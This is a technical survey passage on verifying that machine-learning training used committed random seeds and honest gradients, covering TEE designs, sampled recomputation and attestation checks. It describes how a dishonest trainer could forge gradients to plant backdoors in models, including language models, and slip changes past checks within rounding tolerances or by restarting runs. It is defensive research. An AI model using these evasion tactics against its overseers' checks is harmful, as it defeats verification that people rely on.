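The number of threads can depend on the GPU model, and each thread's index determines which random numbers it computes. The same seed can therefore produce different masks on different GPUs. To regenerate a mask, a verifier needs either the same GPU model or software that copies its thread layout, so the committed settings should name the GPU model.

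### Where a signature check fits

The best place to check the signature is on the CPU, just before it starts the dropout kernel. At that point, the seed and starting position determine the whole mask. PyTorch's standard dropout function uses the GPU's default generator, so the program can check the seed's signature, reseed the generator with it and call the function as usual. One signed seed per step is enough, because the program can derive each layer's seed from it, as it would from a VRF output.

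Checking signatures inside the kernel is impractical. The enclave would have to sign and send every random number separately, and checking a signature takes far longer than zeroing a value.

The check on the CPU must allow some repeated seeds, because treating every repeat as a replay would stop a legitimate run. To save memory, many training programs discard a layer's intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. The recomputation must use the same dropout mask as the forward pass, so PyTorch restores the random number generator's earlier state.

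### Only the generator inside

A call into an enclave takes much longer than an ordinary function call because the processor has to switch protection modes, save and clear its registers, and discard cached memory addresses. On SGX, entering and leaving takes roughly 10,000 processor cycles. With one call per training step, the calls would take a billion cycles over 100,000 steps, or a quarter of a second in total at 4 GHz. If the program instead made a separate call for each of the 1,048,576 values in a dropout mask, the calls for a single layer would take 2.6 seconds in every step.

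Checking a signature takes about a tenth of a millisecond, which adds ten seconds over 100,000 steps. Intercepting random calls in Python may well add more time, since RNGGuard's static mode slowed training noticeably without checking any signatures.

The builder has to change every place where the framework takes a seed, including the data-loader workers and the distributed sampler. The trusted program needs only a generator, a keyed hash and signing code, so one person can read all of it. But the rest of the framework stays outside, where a dishonest trainer can delete the signature check. This split therefore suits a customer who trusts the framework but not the source of its random numbers, or one who will have someone recompute parts of the run.

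### The whole framework in an enclave

Putting the whole framework in an enclave prevents the trainer from deleting the check. *TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues, 2019) does this with Google's TensorFlow. It uses SCONE, which replaces the standard C library so that existing programs can run in SGX enclaves with fewer changes.

Kunkel and colleagues had to rewrite the training loop in C++ because Python loads libraries while it runs. SGX fixes an enclave's measurement before any thread can enter, so the measurement wouldn't cover those libraries. SCONE turns off this kind of loading by default, and it also lacked a system call that TensorFlow's Python package needed. In C++, they had to manually create the threads that read images and fill queues, which the Python version creates automatically.

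Users could still define a network in Python and export it to the enclave. But if they exported the initial weights too, those weights had already come from a random number generator outside the enclave. To protect them, users have to export the network without weights and initialise it inside the enclave.

Kunkel and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps on a server processor from 2017. The enclave made training roughly four times slower, and the slowdown grew with more threads. With one training thread, the run took 3.0 times as long as in SCONE's simulation mode, which has no hardware protection. With four threads, it took 6.0 times as long, because the extra threads nearly doubled the time in the enclave but hardly changed it in simulation.

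One reason was the shortage of protected memory. The enclave had about 90 MB, and when it needed more, the machine had to encrypt some of its contents and move them to ordinary memory, then decrypt and check them when the program needed them again. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that this also slowed their test of a trained image classifier. The model used 163 MB and the whole process about 330 MB. The classifier processed 0.85 images per second in the enclave and 2.69 without protection.

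*SECURETF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) extended the system to Python programs and to training on several machines. Memory was still limited, to about 94 MB, but the same 163 MB classifier took only 1.12 times as long in the enclave as in simulation mode, whereas the figures from *TensorSCONE* imply a ratio of 2.7. The newer test used a single thread on a desktop computer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The smallest model, at 42 MB, slowed down the most, by a factor of 1.39, although it should have slowed down the least if memory were the only problem.

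Later Xeon server processors raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes, so the old figures are a poor guide to memory costs on current SGX servers. The lack of GPU support remains a problem. SGX protects only code that runs on the CPU, so both systems do all their training there.

### Replies from the host

An enclave also depends on the host's operating system for files, network connections and other services. In an Iago attack, the host replies to the enclave's requests with values chosen to cause harm. For example, the enclave may request free memory and receive the address of memory that already holds its own data. If the enclave doesn't check the address, it overwrites that data.

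TensorSCONE and secureTF check the host's replies for manipulated pointers and out-of-bounds values, and they encrypt files and network traffic. But a bounds check can't recognise bad random numbers. If a library asks the operating system for 32 random bytes and the enclave software forwards the request, the host can return any 32 bytes and pass the check, because the length is correct. The builder has to redirect all such requests to the processor's hardware generator. Libraries that take a seed from the clock also need to be seeded from that generator, because the host can set the clock.

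The host can influence the order of the data even if every random number is sound. A program may build its list of examples from a directory listing, and the host can return the file names in any order. Sorting the names before shuffling removes the effect. Some loaders take examples from a queue that several threads fill. The host controls when each thread runs, so it can affect which examples are in the queue when the program picks one. A loader can avoid this by assigning every example a fixed place before starting the threads.

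### A GPU outside the boundary

Slalom was an early attempt to combine an enclave with an untrusted GPU. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) designed it for finished models, where most of the work is matrix multiplication. The enclave sends an input matrix $X$ to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights $W$ and returns a result $Y$. The enclave then picks a secret random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$Y r = X (W r)$$

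If $Y$ is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. For square matrices with 4,096 rows, multiplying $X$ by $W$ the standard way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. The enclave handles the other operations itself. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs as an enclave running everything itself when it only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the data from the GPU.

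Training is harder to divide this way. Slalom computes $Wr$ in advance, which works only while the weights stay the same, and training changes them at every step. Slalom also converts the numbers to integers so that the test is exact, but training normally uses floating-point numbers, which CPUs and GPUs may round differently. The division would suit dropout, since the enclave could apply the mask itself between two multiplications. But the values would have to cross the boundary at every layer, which for 256 examples and 4,096 units means about 4 MB in each direction.

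Ge and colleagues move much less data by letting the GPU compute a whole training step. Their TEE is an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 CPUs and 512 GB of memory. At each step, the GPU computes a gradient for every example, clips these gradients and sends only their average to the TEE. The TEE adds the privacy noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It also recomputes randomly chosen steps to check the GPU's work.

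Sending only the average gradient greatly reduces the amount of data sent. If a model has one million trainable weights and each number takes four bytes, one gradient takes 4 MB, and sending 256 separate gradients would take about 1 GB per step.

The TEE releases the seed for that step's noise rather than sending back the new weights. The GPU uses the seed to generate the same noise and applies the same update to its own copy of the weights. The TEE releases the seed only after the GPU has committed to its gradient, so the trainer can't tailor the gradient to the noise.

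This means that the trainer learns the noise. Keeping the seed inside the TEE wouldn't prevent that if the GPU received the new weights instead. With the ordinary update rule, the trainer could calculate the noise from the old weights, the new weights and its own average gradient $\bar g_t$:

$$\frac{z_t}{|B|} = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta_t} - \bar g_t$$

The design still protects people's data from anyone who receives only the finished model. That is its purpose, since the trainer already has the data. Hiding the noise from the trainer would require a GPU that the trainer can't read.

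The builder has to rewrite the training loop so that the TEE and the GPU keep identical copies of the weights and the optimiser's state. The TEE needs the model, the data and a complete training framework to recompute a gradient, and in this system it runs them on a full operating system. The verifier has to trust both the framework and the operating system, so the split reduces the time spent on trusted computation much more than it reduces the amount of trusted code.

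On language-model tasks, the split framework took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary DP-SGD on the GPU when the TEE checked a tenth of the steps. On CIFAR-10, where each check takes about 20 times as long, checking 2% of the steps added 13.0% to the training time and checking 5% added 30.6%. Much of the delay came from waiting for the TEE's reply. In one test with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, this wait accounted for up to 47 of the 84 extra seconds in an epoch.

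Training language models entirely inside the same virtual machine, without a GPU, took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. For CIFAR-10, it took about 20 times as long. For the larger RoBERTa model, trained to match duplicate questions, an epoch took 29 minutes on the GPU, 32 minutes with the split and an estimated 4 hours and 20 minutes inside the TEE. Ge and colleagues estimated the TEE times for language models from five training steps. These ratios mostly reflect the difference between a CPU and a GPU, so they would be larger with a faster GPU. The fourfold slowdown of TensorSCONE, by contrast, compares a CPU with a CPU.

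The overhead is also low because Ge and colleagues trained the language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Training all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model would require sending a 28 GB gradient at every step, assuming four bytes per number.

### A confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU

A GPU with a protected mode can do the heavy arithmetic inside the trusted part of the system. According to Intel (2024), the framework can run unmodified, but the operating system needs some adaptation for TDX. The machine also needs a GPU driver that supports the protected mode, and the verifier has to check evidence from both the processor and the GPU.

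The slowdown depends mainly on how much data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The virtual machine has to encrypt the data and copy it to a shared area, called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. Once the data and weights are in the GPU's own memory, the calculations run at close to normal speed.

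Training on several GPUs moves far more data, because they must combine their gradients at every step. A common method passes parts of the gradients around a ring of GPUs, and each transfer needs encryption, decryption and a check for tampering. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown with four protected GPUs in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. A training step took 8 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Four protected Hopper GPUs can therefore be slower than a single unprotected one.

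Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs are meant to remove most of this overhead. They support TEE-IO, a standard that lets a virtual machine accept a device into its trusted area and exchange data with it over a protected connection, without a bounce buffer. Intel's Xeon 6 processors include Intel's version, TDX Connect. The operating system and the device's software must also support TEE-IO.

Nvidia advertises nearly the same throughput on Blackwell with protection as without it, but the slowdown will depend on the model and the number of GPUs. A builder should therefore time a few hundred steps in both modes before choosing this design. Many companies will also keep using older GPUs, and Ge and colleagues point out that the V100, A100 and RTX 4090 have no protected mode.

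The table compares the designs. The times have different baselines, so they show the overhead of each choice in its own setting but can't be used to rank the designs by speed.

| What runs inside | What the builder rewrites | What the verifier has to trust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only | Every place that takes a seed | The generator and signing code, plus the framework unless someone checks its work | About ten seconds more per 100,000 steps (estimate, without the cost of intercepting calls) |
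| Generator, optimiser and checks, with an ordinary GPU outside | The training loop and the exchange with the GPU | An operating system and a full framework | 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on the GPU for language models; 13.0% to 30.6% for CIFAR-10 |
| Whole framework in an SGX enclave | Build settings and libraries; in TensorSCONE, also the training loop | The framework and the enclave software | About 4 times as long as on an unprotected CPU |
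| Whole framework in a confidential virtual machine without a GPU | Very little | An operating system and the framework | 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU for language models; about 20 times for CIFAR-10 |
| Whole framework in a confidential virtual machine with protected GPUs | Very little | An operating system, the framework, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware | With four GPUs, 8 times as long on average as without protection (2025) |

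For dropout masks and data order, the best tradeoff is usually to keep only the random number generator inside the trusted environment and have someone recompute parts of the run later. For privacy noise on older GPUs, the design by Ge and colleagues is the most practical. A builder with Blackwell GPUs should try the confidential virtual machine first, because it avoids both rewriting the framework and checking an untrusted GPU.

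### The end of SGX

Anyone building such a framework now also has to consider how long the hardware will remain available. On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would stop including SGX in its processors after the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. That generation is due to launch in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. It had earlier told customers that it had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon processors.

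Intel will concentrate on TDX instead. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets this as an implicit admission that AMD, which protected whole virtual machines from the start, had made the better choice for cloud providers. Some users had already left SGX, including Phala (2025), which runs a confidential computing network and announced a move to TDX and Nvidia's protected mode after researchers extracted SGX attestation keys.

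Moving to TDX avoids most of the work that made TensorSCONE difficult. Python can load its libraries normally, and the framework doesn't need a special C library or a training loop in C++. TDX can also work with a protected GPU. The drawback is that the trusted part includes the operating system. Antipov (2026) explains in *Конец эпохи SGX* that organisations that use SGX to verify particular software components will have to redesign that protection. Intel has published guidance for the move.

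Adding an operating system can increase a random-number generator's trusted code a thousandfold, though it makes only a modest difference to a framework that already includes millions of lines of code. The builder can limit the increase by putting the generator in its own virtual machine, with a stripped-down Linux kernel and no disk, remote login or unnecessary drivers. The training framework then runs in a different virtual machine or outside the TEE. This still leaves more code to inspect than an enclave would, and the generator needs the startup rule for Linux randomness, which an SGX enclave doesn't need.

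SGX is still usable for a generator that only has to work for a few years. But a new system should keep the seed derivation, labels and signature format independent of SGX, so that the builder can later replace the hardware without changing the rest of the protocol.

### Updating the framework

A software update can break a defence that relies on recomputing a training run, even if the hardware stays the same. PyTorch's developers don't promise that a seed will produce the same results in different releases. PyTorch's compiler, which combines operations to speed up training, also generates different random numbers from the standard mode by default. The verifier therefore has to keep the exact software version for as long as it may need to recompute the run.

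If only the generator is inside the TEE, updating the framework doesn't change the measurement, so the attestation will look the same even if a new version of a layer draws its random numbers in its own kernel instead of calling the protected function. The builder therefore has to repeat the search for random choices after each update. If the framework is also inside, every update changes the measurement, and the verifier has to approve the new one. With a confidential virtual machine, security updates to the operating system can also require approval, and delaying it leaves known flaws in place.

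When the TEE checks results from an ordinary GPU outside the boundary, it has to tolerate small rounding differences. Ge and colleagues set these tolerances for a particular combination of hardware and software. The builder has to take new measurements after changing the GPU family or the TEE's calculation software, and has to test whether the old tolerances still fit after changing the GPU's software.

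Modified frameworks also tend to fall behind new releases of the original. secureTF, published in 2021, used TensorFlow 1.9.0, which dates from 2018. Using SCONE meant turning off a compiler option and dealing with a library that worked only with the usual C library. Each new TensorFlow release could require similar changes.

### Training on many machines

With many machines, the verifier needs evidence from each TEE, and the TEEs have to agree on the random numbers. If every machine drew its own master seed, the trainer could keep restarting a machine until it drew a seed the trainer liked. One registered TEE should therefore draw the master seed, check the other TEEs' attestation reports, and then send them the seed over encrypted connections.

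Quoc and colleagues built a service that could do this job. It runs in an enclave, checks each new machine's attestation and sends it the keys it needs. The service has no configuration settings, to prevent an administrator from changing its behaviour. Checking a machine and sending the keys takes about 17 milliseconds, compared with 325 when each check goes over the internet to Intel's attestation service. Checking 1,000 machines one after another would therefore take about 17 seconds instead of more than five minutes, which matters most when a cloud system often adds machines or replaces failed ones.

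The seeds also need new labels. When GPUs train on different examples, each should use different dropout masks, so the label has to include the GPU's index. When several GPUs share the work of one layer, some of them may need the same mask, so the committed settings have to specify which GPUs share one.

A dishonest trainer can also re-draw the random choices by changing the number of machines. If 64 GPUs share the data and four drop out, the framework divides the examples among the remaining 60, and many examples get different augmentation and dropout. The trainer could fake failures until it got a combination it liked, using only validly signed seeds. The builder can prevent this by deriving the random choices for each example from its position in the whole mini-batch instead of from the GPU or worker that processes it. This works as long as the size of the whole mini-batch stays the same.

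## Checking that the trainer used the numbers it was given

A dishonest trainer can defeat signed seeds by changing a few lines of the dropout layer. The altered layer takes a seed, checks the signature and the labels, and then drops whichever values the trainer prefers. The verifier finds nothing wrong because every signature or VRF proof is genuine. Yuan and colleagues rule this out only by assuming that the framework is unmodified.

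Logging each layer's inputs and outputs doesn't reveal that a dropout layer has dropped the wrong values, because the altered layer still keeps to the dropout rate and rescales correctly. A checker has to work out which values the seed should have dropped. The simplest way is to repeat the training step from the same weights, mini-batch and seeds, and compare the gradients. A different dropout mask, a swapped example or an altered image crop will nearly always change the gradient, so one comparison covers almost every random choice in the step. Repeating every step would take as much work as training the model again, so practical systems repeat a random sample of steps.

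### Random recomputation in GINN

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues had built such a system a year before the dropout attacks appeared. In *GINN*, the enclave supplies the initial weights as well as the seeds. It clips (limits the size of) the gradient that the GPU returns, updates the weights and saves an authenticated copy of them outside the enclave. To check a step it has selected, it later loads the weights from before that step and repeats the forward and backward passes with the same seeds, while the GPU continues training. If the enclave finds no violation by the end of training, it signs a hash of the final weights, the training data, the model's version number and the customer's public key.

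Checking a random sample would be nearly useless without the clipping. Suppose the attacker has secretly trained a backdoored model with weights $\theta^*$. At the last step, the GPU can report the gradient

$$g = \frac{\theta_t - \theta^*}{\eta_t}$$

and the ordinary update rule then replaces the honest weights with $\theta^*$. An enclave that checks one step in ten would miss this nine times out of ten.

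Clipping limits every entry of the gradient to a narrow range, so the attacker has to spread the change over many steps and risk a check at each one. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the range was ±0.0005 and the initial learning rate was 0.1. Ignoring momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, a weight could move by at most 0.00005 per step and would need at least 200 steps to move by 0.01. Clipping matters less with Adam, the optimiser in the MNIST and traffic-sign tests. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the learning rate already limits the step.

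To see how many training steps an attack takes, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues planted backdoors in the usual way, with marked, falsely labelled images. Their simulated attacker stopped once the backdoor worked and resumed if honest training weakened it. Backdoors planted early faded before training ended, and those planted late barely took hold because the learning rate had fallen. Attacks on randomly chosen steps failed altogether.

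The largest test retrained about half the weights of ResNet34, an image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives the share of steps the enclave must check to catch the attack with 99.9% probability.

| Clipping limit | Classes the backdoor affects | Forged steps | Accuracy on normal images | Backdoor success | Share to check |
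|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 280 | 71% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 2,540 | 57% | 99% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 50 | 181 | 71% | 93% | 3.8% |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 1,380 | 57% | 92% | 0.5% |

The tight limit made the attack take about eight or nine times as long, but it also lowered accuracy without any attack to about 61%, compared with about 72% under a looser limit. On CIFAR-10, tight clipping did little harm as long as the learning rate was suitable. Lowering the ImageNet limit from 5 to 2 didn't slow the attack. Training without clipping failed, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the looser limits helped.

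Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that their system is 2 to 20 times as fast as training inside the enclave. A customer would care more about how it compares with an unchecked GPU. For ResNet34, their GPU processed about 60 images per second, while the enclave processed 1.4, or 1.8 when it tested matrix products with random vectors, as Slalom does. At the 1.8 rate, an enclave that checks a tenth of the steps can keep up with only 18 images per second, so the GPU is idle most of the time. If it checks 2.4% of the steps, it can keep up with 75, and the GPU can run at full speed.

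### Committing to a gradient before seeing the noise

Ge and colleagues apply the same idea to DP-SGD. Before training, the TEE draws one master seed for the mini-batches and another for the noise, and gives the GPU only the first. Each step then runs in this order:

1. The GPU works out the mini-batch from the seed and computes the average clipped gradient.
2. The GPU sends the TEE the average and the list of examples it used. After this it can't change either.
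3. The TEE compares the list with the seed. It also rejects any average longer than the clipping limit $C$, allowing 0.01% for rounding.
4. The TEE makes a secret random draw, which selects the step for checking with probability $p$.
5. If the draw selects the step, the TEE saves what it needs to repeat the calculation and adds the job to a queue.
6. The TEE releases the seed for this step's noise, and both sides update their weights.

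If the GPU had the noise seed before step 2, it could subtract the upcoming noise from its gradient, as far as the length limit allowed. The TEE would then add genuine noise, but the earlier subtraction would cancel it.

The secret draw also has to come after the commitment. If the TEE chose all the steps to check at the start, a single leak from its memory would show the trainer where it was safe to cheat. The trainer may infer from a slow reply that the TEE is checking the previous step, but the draws are independent, so this doesn't help it predict the next draw.

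The length limit serves the same purpose as the clipping in GINN. It applies to every step, whether or not the TEE checks that step, and caps how far one forged gradient can move the model's parameters.

The TEE lets training continue while checks are pending, but it issues a certificate only after all of them have passed. A check that fails late can therefore invalidate the whole run.

This protocol has seeds for mini-batches and noise but none for dropout, and Ge and colleagues switched off every dropout layer in their attack experiments. Protecting dropout as well requires a seed for each layer, as in GINN. The TEE's processor and the GPU also have to produce the same dropout mask from that seed, which PyTorch's standard generators don't do.

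### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose the trainer forges the gradient at $M$ steps. Each forgery escapes the check with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so all $M$ escape with probability $(1-p)^M$, and the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

| Forged steps | 2% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
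| 40 | 55.4% | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 120 | 91.1% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Fifty forgeries are as risky in a run of 5,000 steps as in one of 500,000, but the TEE has to do a hundred times as many checks in the longer run. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues reach a similar result by starting from the share of forged steps, $f$. To catch an attack with probability $P$, the enclave needs about

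$$k = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

checks. If the attacker forges 70 steps in a million, a 99.9% chance of detection takes about 99,000 checks, or a tenth of the run.

Ge and colleagues measured an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9% for language models when the TEE checked 10% of the steps. Checking 15% raised the overhead to between 11.7% and 30.2%, because the TEE's processors had trouble keeping up with the checks for the larger models. The CIFAR-10 overheads are for checking only 2% of the steps, a rate at which the TEE would miss an attack with 50 forgeries more than a third of the time.

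A TEE could also check more often in the phases of training when forgeries have the most effect, which for RoBERTa was about a fifth of the way through. Ge and colleagues suggest varying the rate this way but used a constant rate in all their experiments.

The formula covers a single run. If the trainer can start again after a failed check, about one attempt in 68 will get 40 forgeries past the TEE. Failed attempts take little compute, because the first forgery the TEE catches is, on average, the tenth. Ge and colleagues propose that the TEE store a permanent failure flag where rollback protection is available. The trainer could still start a new copy of the TEE, so the verifier should also count failed runs in the same register as abandoned draws.

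### Rounding differences as cover

A GPU and a TEE round differently, so their gradients differ slightly even when the trainer is honest, and clipping can magnify these differences. The TEE has to tolerate them, and a dishonest trainer can hide small changes within that tolerance.

Ge and colleagues measure the difference as a fraction of the clipping limit:

$$z = \frac{\|g_{\text{GPU}} - g_{\text{TEE}}\|_2}{C}$$

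On most honest steps $z$ is tiny, but on a few it is ten times its usual size. To let those steps through, the check accepts values up to about 0.012 for RoBERTa. If the trainer could use the whole tolerance at each of the 14,210 steps of a run, its changes would add up to 168 times the clipping limit, as much as 168 full-strength forgeries, without failing a check.

To prevent this, the TEE keeps a record of the differences it accepts. It first repeats the step with ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the difference $z$ is at most 0.0016, it accepts the step and adds $z$ to a running total, and it stops the run when the total passes 0.088. If $z$ is larger, it repeats the calculation with more precise 64-bit numbers. If the difference is still above 0.012, it stops the run. Otherwise it counts the step as an exception, and it stops the run at the 26th exception. CIFAR-10 needs no 64-bit stage because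 honest runs on it don't produce these rare large differences.

The records cover only the checked steps, but they also limit what the trainer can do at other steps, because it can't tell in advance which steps will be checked. For RoBERTa with 10% of steps checked, the trainer has at most a 5% chance of making small changes that add up to more than 5.5 times the clipping limit over a whole run without being detected. The corresponding threshold is 9.5 times the limit for GPT-2 and 2.5 times for CIFAR-10.

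In tests on the two language models, small changes steered the weights in proportion to the size of the change, so an allowance of 9.5 lets the trainer steer them about as much as nine or ten forged steps would. If the trainer can get the effect of ten forged steps without risking detection, the chance of catching an attack as strong as 40 forgeries falls from 98.5% to 95.8%. The 5% risk is in addition to this drop.

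The tolerance is loose enough to allow tampering with a single example. In a mini-batch of 256, completely reversing one example's gradient changes the average by at most $2/256 = 0.0078$ times the clipping limit, which is below the tolerance of 0.012. A trainer could do this repeatedly without failing a check outright, and only the count of exceptions would stop it, after about 260 such steps on average.

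There is little evidence on how often these limits would stop an honest run. Ge and colleagues chose them from honest trial runs and then tested them on only one new run, with RoBERTa, where the chance of a false alarm was negligible. The GPT-2 limits leave the least margin. If honest rounding differences were 30% larger than in the trial runs, the estimated risk would exceed the target of one false alarm in 1,000 runs. The limits also apply only to runs of the length they were set for, because honest differences also add up over a run.

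### What a few forged steps can achieve

If the TEE checks a tenth of the steps, a trainer who forges a single gradient goes undetected 90% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this on the grounds that a few forgeries gain the trainer very little.

To test that, they simulated the attack that pulls the official model towards a second one trained without privacy noise. The trainer aimed for either the second model's weights at the same stage of training, its nearest saved weights, or its final weights. At each forged step, it searched for the gradient within the length limit that would bring the two models closest together. It also placed its forgeries around the point in training where they would have the most effect.

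With 50 forged steps and a privacy level of $\varepsilon = 2$, the best attack improved the result by less than one point on every task except Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where accuracy rose by about 2.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the attacks didn't help consistently. Ge and colleagues therefore required the TEE to reliably catch a trainer who forges 50 or more steps.

This threshold may be too high when the privacy noise is weaker. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 120 forged steps, accuracy hardly changed at $\varepsilon = 2$ or $4$, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ it rose from 72.2% to 85.4%. The model without privacy noise reached 92.4%. All the accuracy tests with 50 steps used $\varepsilon = 2$, so a builder who plans to use a larger $\varepsilon$ should repeat them.

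Ge and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which are attempts to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. On Purchase and CIFAR-10, one of these attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 whether or not the trainer had cheated, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.62 on the models without privacy noise.

Their theorem about the worst case is much less reassuring. It covers a trainer who wants to expose one person instead of improving the model. This trainer could send a gradient of length $C$ in one direction if the person's record is in the data, and in the opposite direction if it isn't. The whole gradient then depends on one record, which is far more than the noise is meant to hide. If the trainer does this at $M$ of $T$ steps, with $N$ records in the data, the privacy parameter grows by a factor of about

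$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2 - 1)}$$

Ge and colleagues write that this factor can reach hundreds, but their own settings give far larger values. Their duplicate-question task has 363,846 records and 14,210 steps, so 50 bad steps give a factor of about 43,000. A single bad step gives about 6,100, which raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to roughly 12,000 and leaves no meaningful guarantee. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees every update, so the finished model may reveal less than these figures suggest. But a TEE would have to check nearly every step to rule the attack out.

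Ge and colleagues reply that such an attack wouldn't make the model more accurate, so a trainer who only wants accuracy has no reason to try it. If the forged gradients instead averaged the contributions of many people, the factor could stay close to 1. Their reply is fair for the company in their scenario, which already holds the data and could leak it more easily in other ways. It is less convincing for a rogue employee who can get information out only through the released model.

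### Replay by another party

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on a TEE can ask other people to repeat part of the run on their own GPUs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee for this and assumes that most of its members are honest. The customer publishes the data, settings and seeds before training. The trainer saves its weights at regular intervals, for instance every 2,000 steps, and commits to all of them on a blockchain. A public random value then selects some of the intervals. For each one, the committee members start from the weights saved at its start, repeat the steps and compare their result with the trainer's next saved weights.

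The members compare gradients because comparing weights directly can miss small, targeted changes. Each member computes one gradient at its own final weights and another at the trainer's, using the same mini-batch. The member then compares the spread of the differences with a profile from honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, multiplied by three as a safety margin. In one test with 2,000-step intervals, an attacker tried to change 100 of a language model's predictions while staying within the permitted difference. The attacker changed all 100 when the check measured the overall distance between weights, and none when it used the gradient profile.

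Su and colleagues also caught every case of four simpler kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of the mini-batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with lower precision and altering the inputs. These tests examined every interval, whereas a real committee would open only a few. In their main example, a million steps form 500 intervals and the committee opens 25, so it has a 5% chance of catching a trainer who cheats in only one. Each interval has 2,000 steps, and the ImageNet backdoor with the looser clipping limit needed at most 280 forged steps. A TEE that checked 10% of individual steps would almost certainly catch at least one of those 280.

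In this example, long intervals reduce the stored evidence from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With five committee members, the checks and commitments add 14.3% to the computing work, though this figure comes from training only about 25 million weights of a four-billion-parameter model.

The scheme uses fines to make up for the low chance of detection. The trainer pays a deposit, about $493 in the example, and loses it if a check fails. Under Su and colleagues' formula, at a 5% chance of detection, each extra dollar the trainer could gain from a backdoor adds about $21 to the necessary deposit. The deposit can deter a trainer who wants to save on computing, but a valuable backdoor could require an impractically large one. The committee also sees the training data, so the scheme isn't suitable for private records.

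If GPUs gave exactly repeatable results, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance. Earlier researchers made results repeatable by recording how the trainer rounded its calculations, so the verifier could round the same way. Su and colleagues estimate that this method requires 4.75 times as much extra computing as theirs and about 1,150 times as much storage, or roughly 52 TiB in their example. Other methods restrict the GPU to calculations that always run in the same order, which can also slow training.

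### Learned detectors and zero-knowledge proofs

*VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) checks training without recomputing any of it. It is designed to catch a lazy trainer who, for example, completes 10 of the 100 epochs a customer paid for and fakes the rest. The trainer hands over the weights after every epoch, and a program in an SGX enclave examines how they changed.

The program runs two tests. The first uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and restore the weight changes from honest runs. It makes larger errors on changes unlike those it learned from. The second test checks for changes that are too regular, since weights fluctuate at random in real training. Together, the tests detected weights copied from another model, random noise and smooth curves fitted to the first ten epochs. Updates designed to fool the autoencoder produced smaller errors than honest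 ones, but the second test still detected them.

The check takes about four minutes for networks with roughly 80,000 trainable weights. Larger networks take longer, although examining only 5% of the weights also worked. The verifier first needs honest runs of the same network on similar data. Zhang and colleagues used ten runs of 100 epochs each. They do not aim to detect backdoors. Their detector would probably miss manipulated dropout masks as well, because a trainer who chooses the masks still completes every epoch, and the weights fluctuate much as they would in an honest run.

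Zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest protection. The trainer proves that it carried out every step correctly with the committed data and seeds, without revealing either. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip or a committee, and even a single forged step would make the proof fail. This would stop the attack that exposes one person's record. But Ge and colleagues report that the proofs can increase the work more than 1,000-fold even for models with ten million weights. At that rate, an hour of training becomes six weeks, so for now they are practical only for very small models.

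## Checking the hardware's evidence and the ways it has been forged

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for most models, so a verifier usually has to trust a TEE to draw the random numbers, check the GPU's work, or both. The verifier sees only an attestation report that the trainer passes on, not the TEE itself, so it has to determine whether the report came from the hardware and program it names.

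### Six checks on a report

The verifier should run the checks in the table's order, because the later ones use fields of the report that can't be trusted until the verifier knows who signed them.

| Check | What the verifier does | What it could wrongly accept without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Follows the signatures from the report up to the chip maker's root certificate | A report that the trainer wrote and signed on an ordinary computer |
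| Firmware level and revocations | Compares the firmware with a minimum version, and the certificates with the maker's list of revoked ones | A report from a genuine chip with a known flaw, or one signed with a key known to be stolen |
| Debug setting | Confirms that debugging is off | The right generator in a TEE whose memory the host can read, including the master seed |
| Measurement | Rebuilds the program from inspected source code and compares the hashes | Any other program on genuine hardware, such as a generator with the trainer's favourite seeds built in |
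| Freshness value | Looks for its own random challenge in the report | An old report, perhaps from before someone tampered with the machine |
| Signing key | Looks for a hash of the generator's public key in the report | An honest generator's report next to seeds that the trainer signed itself |

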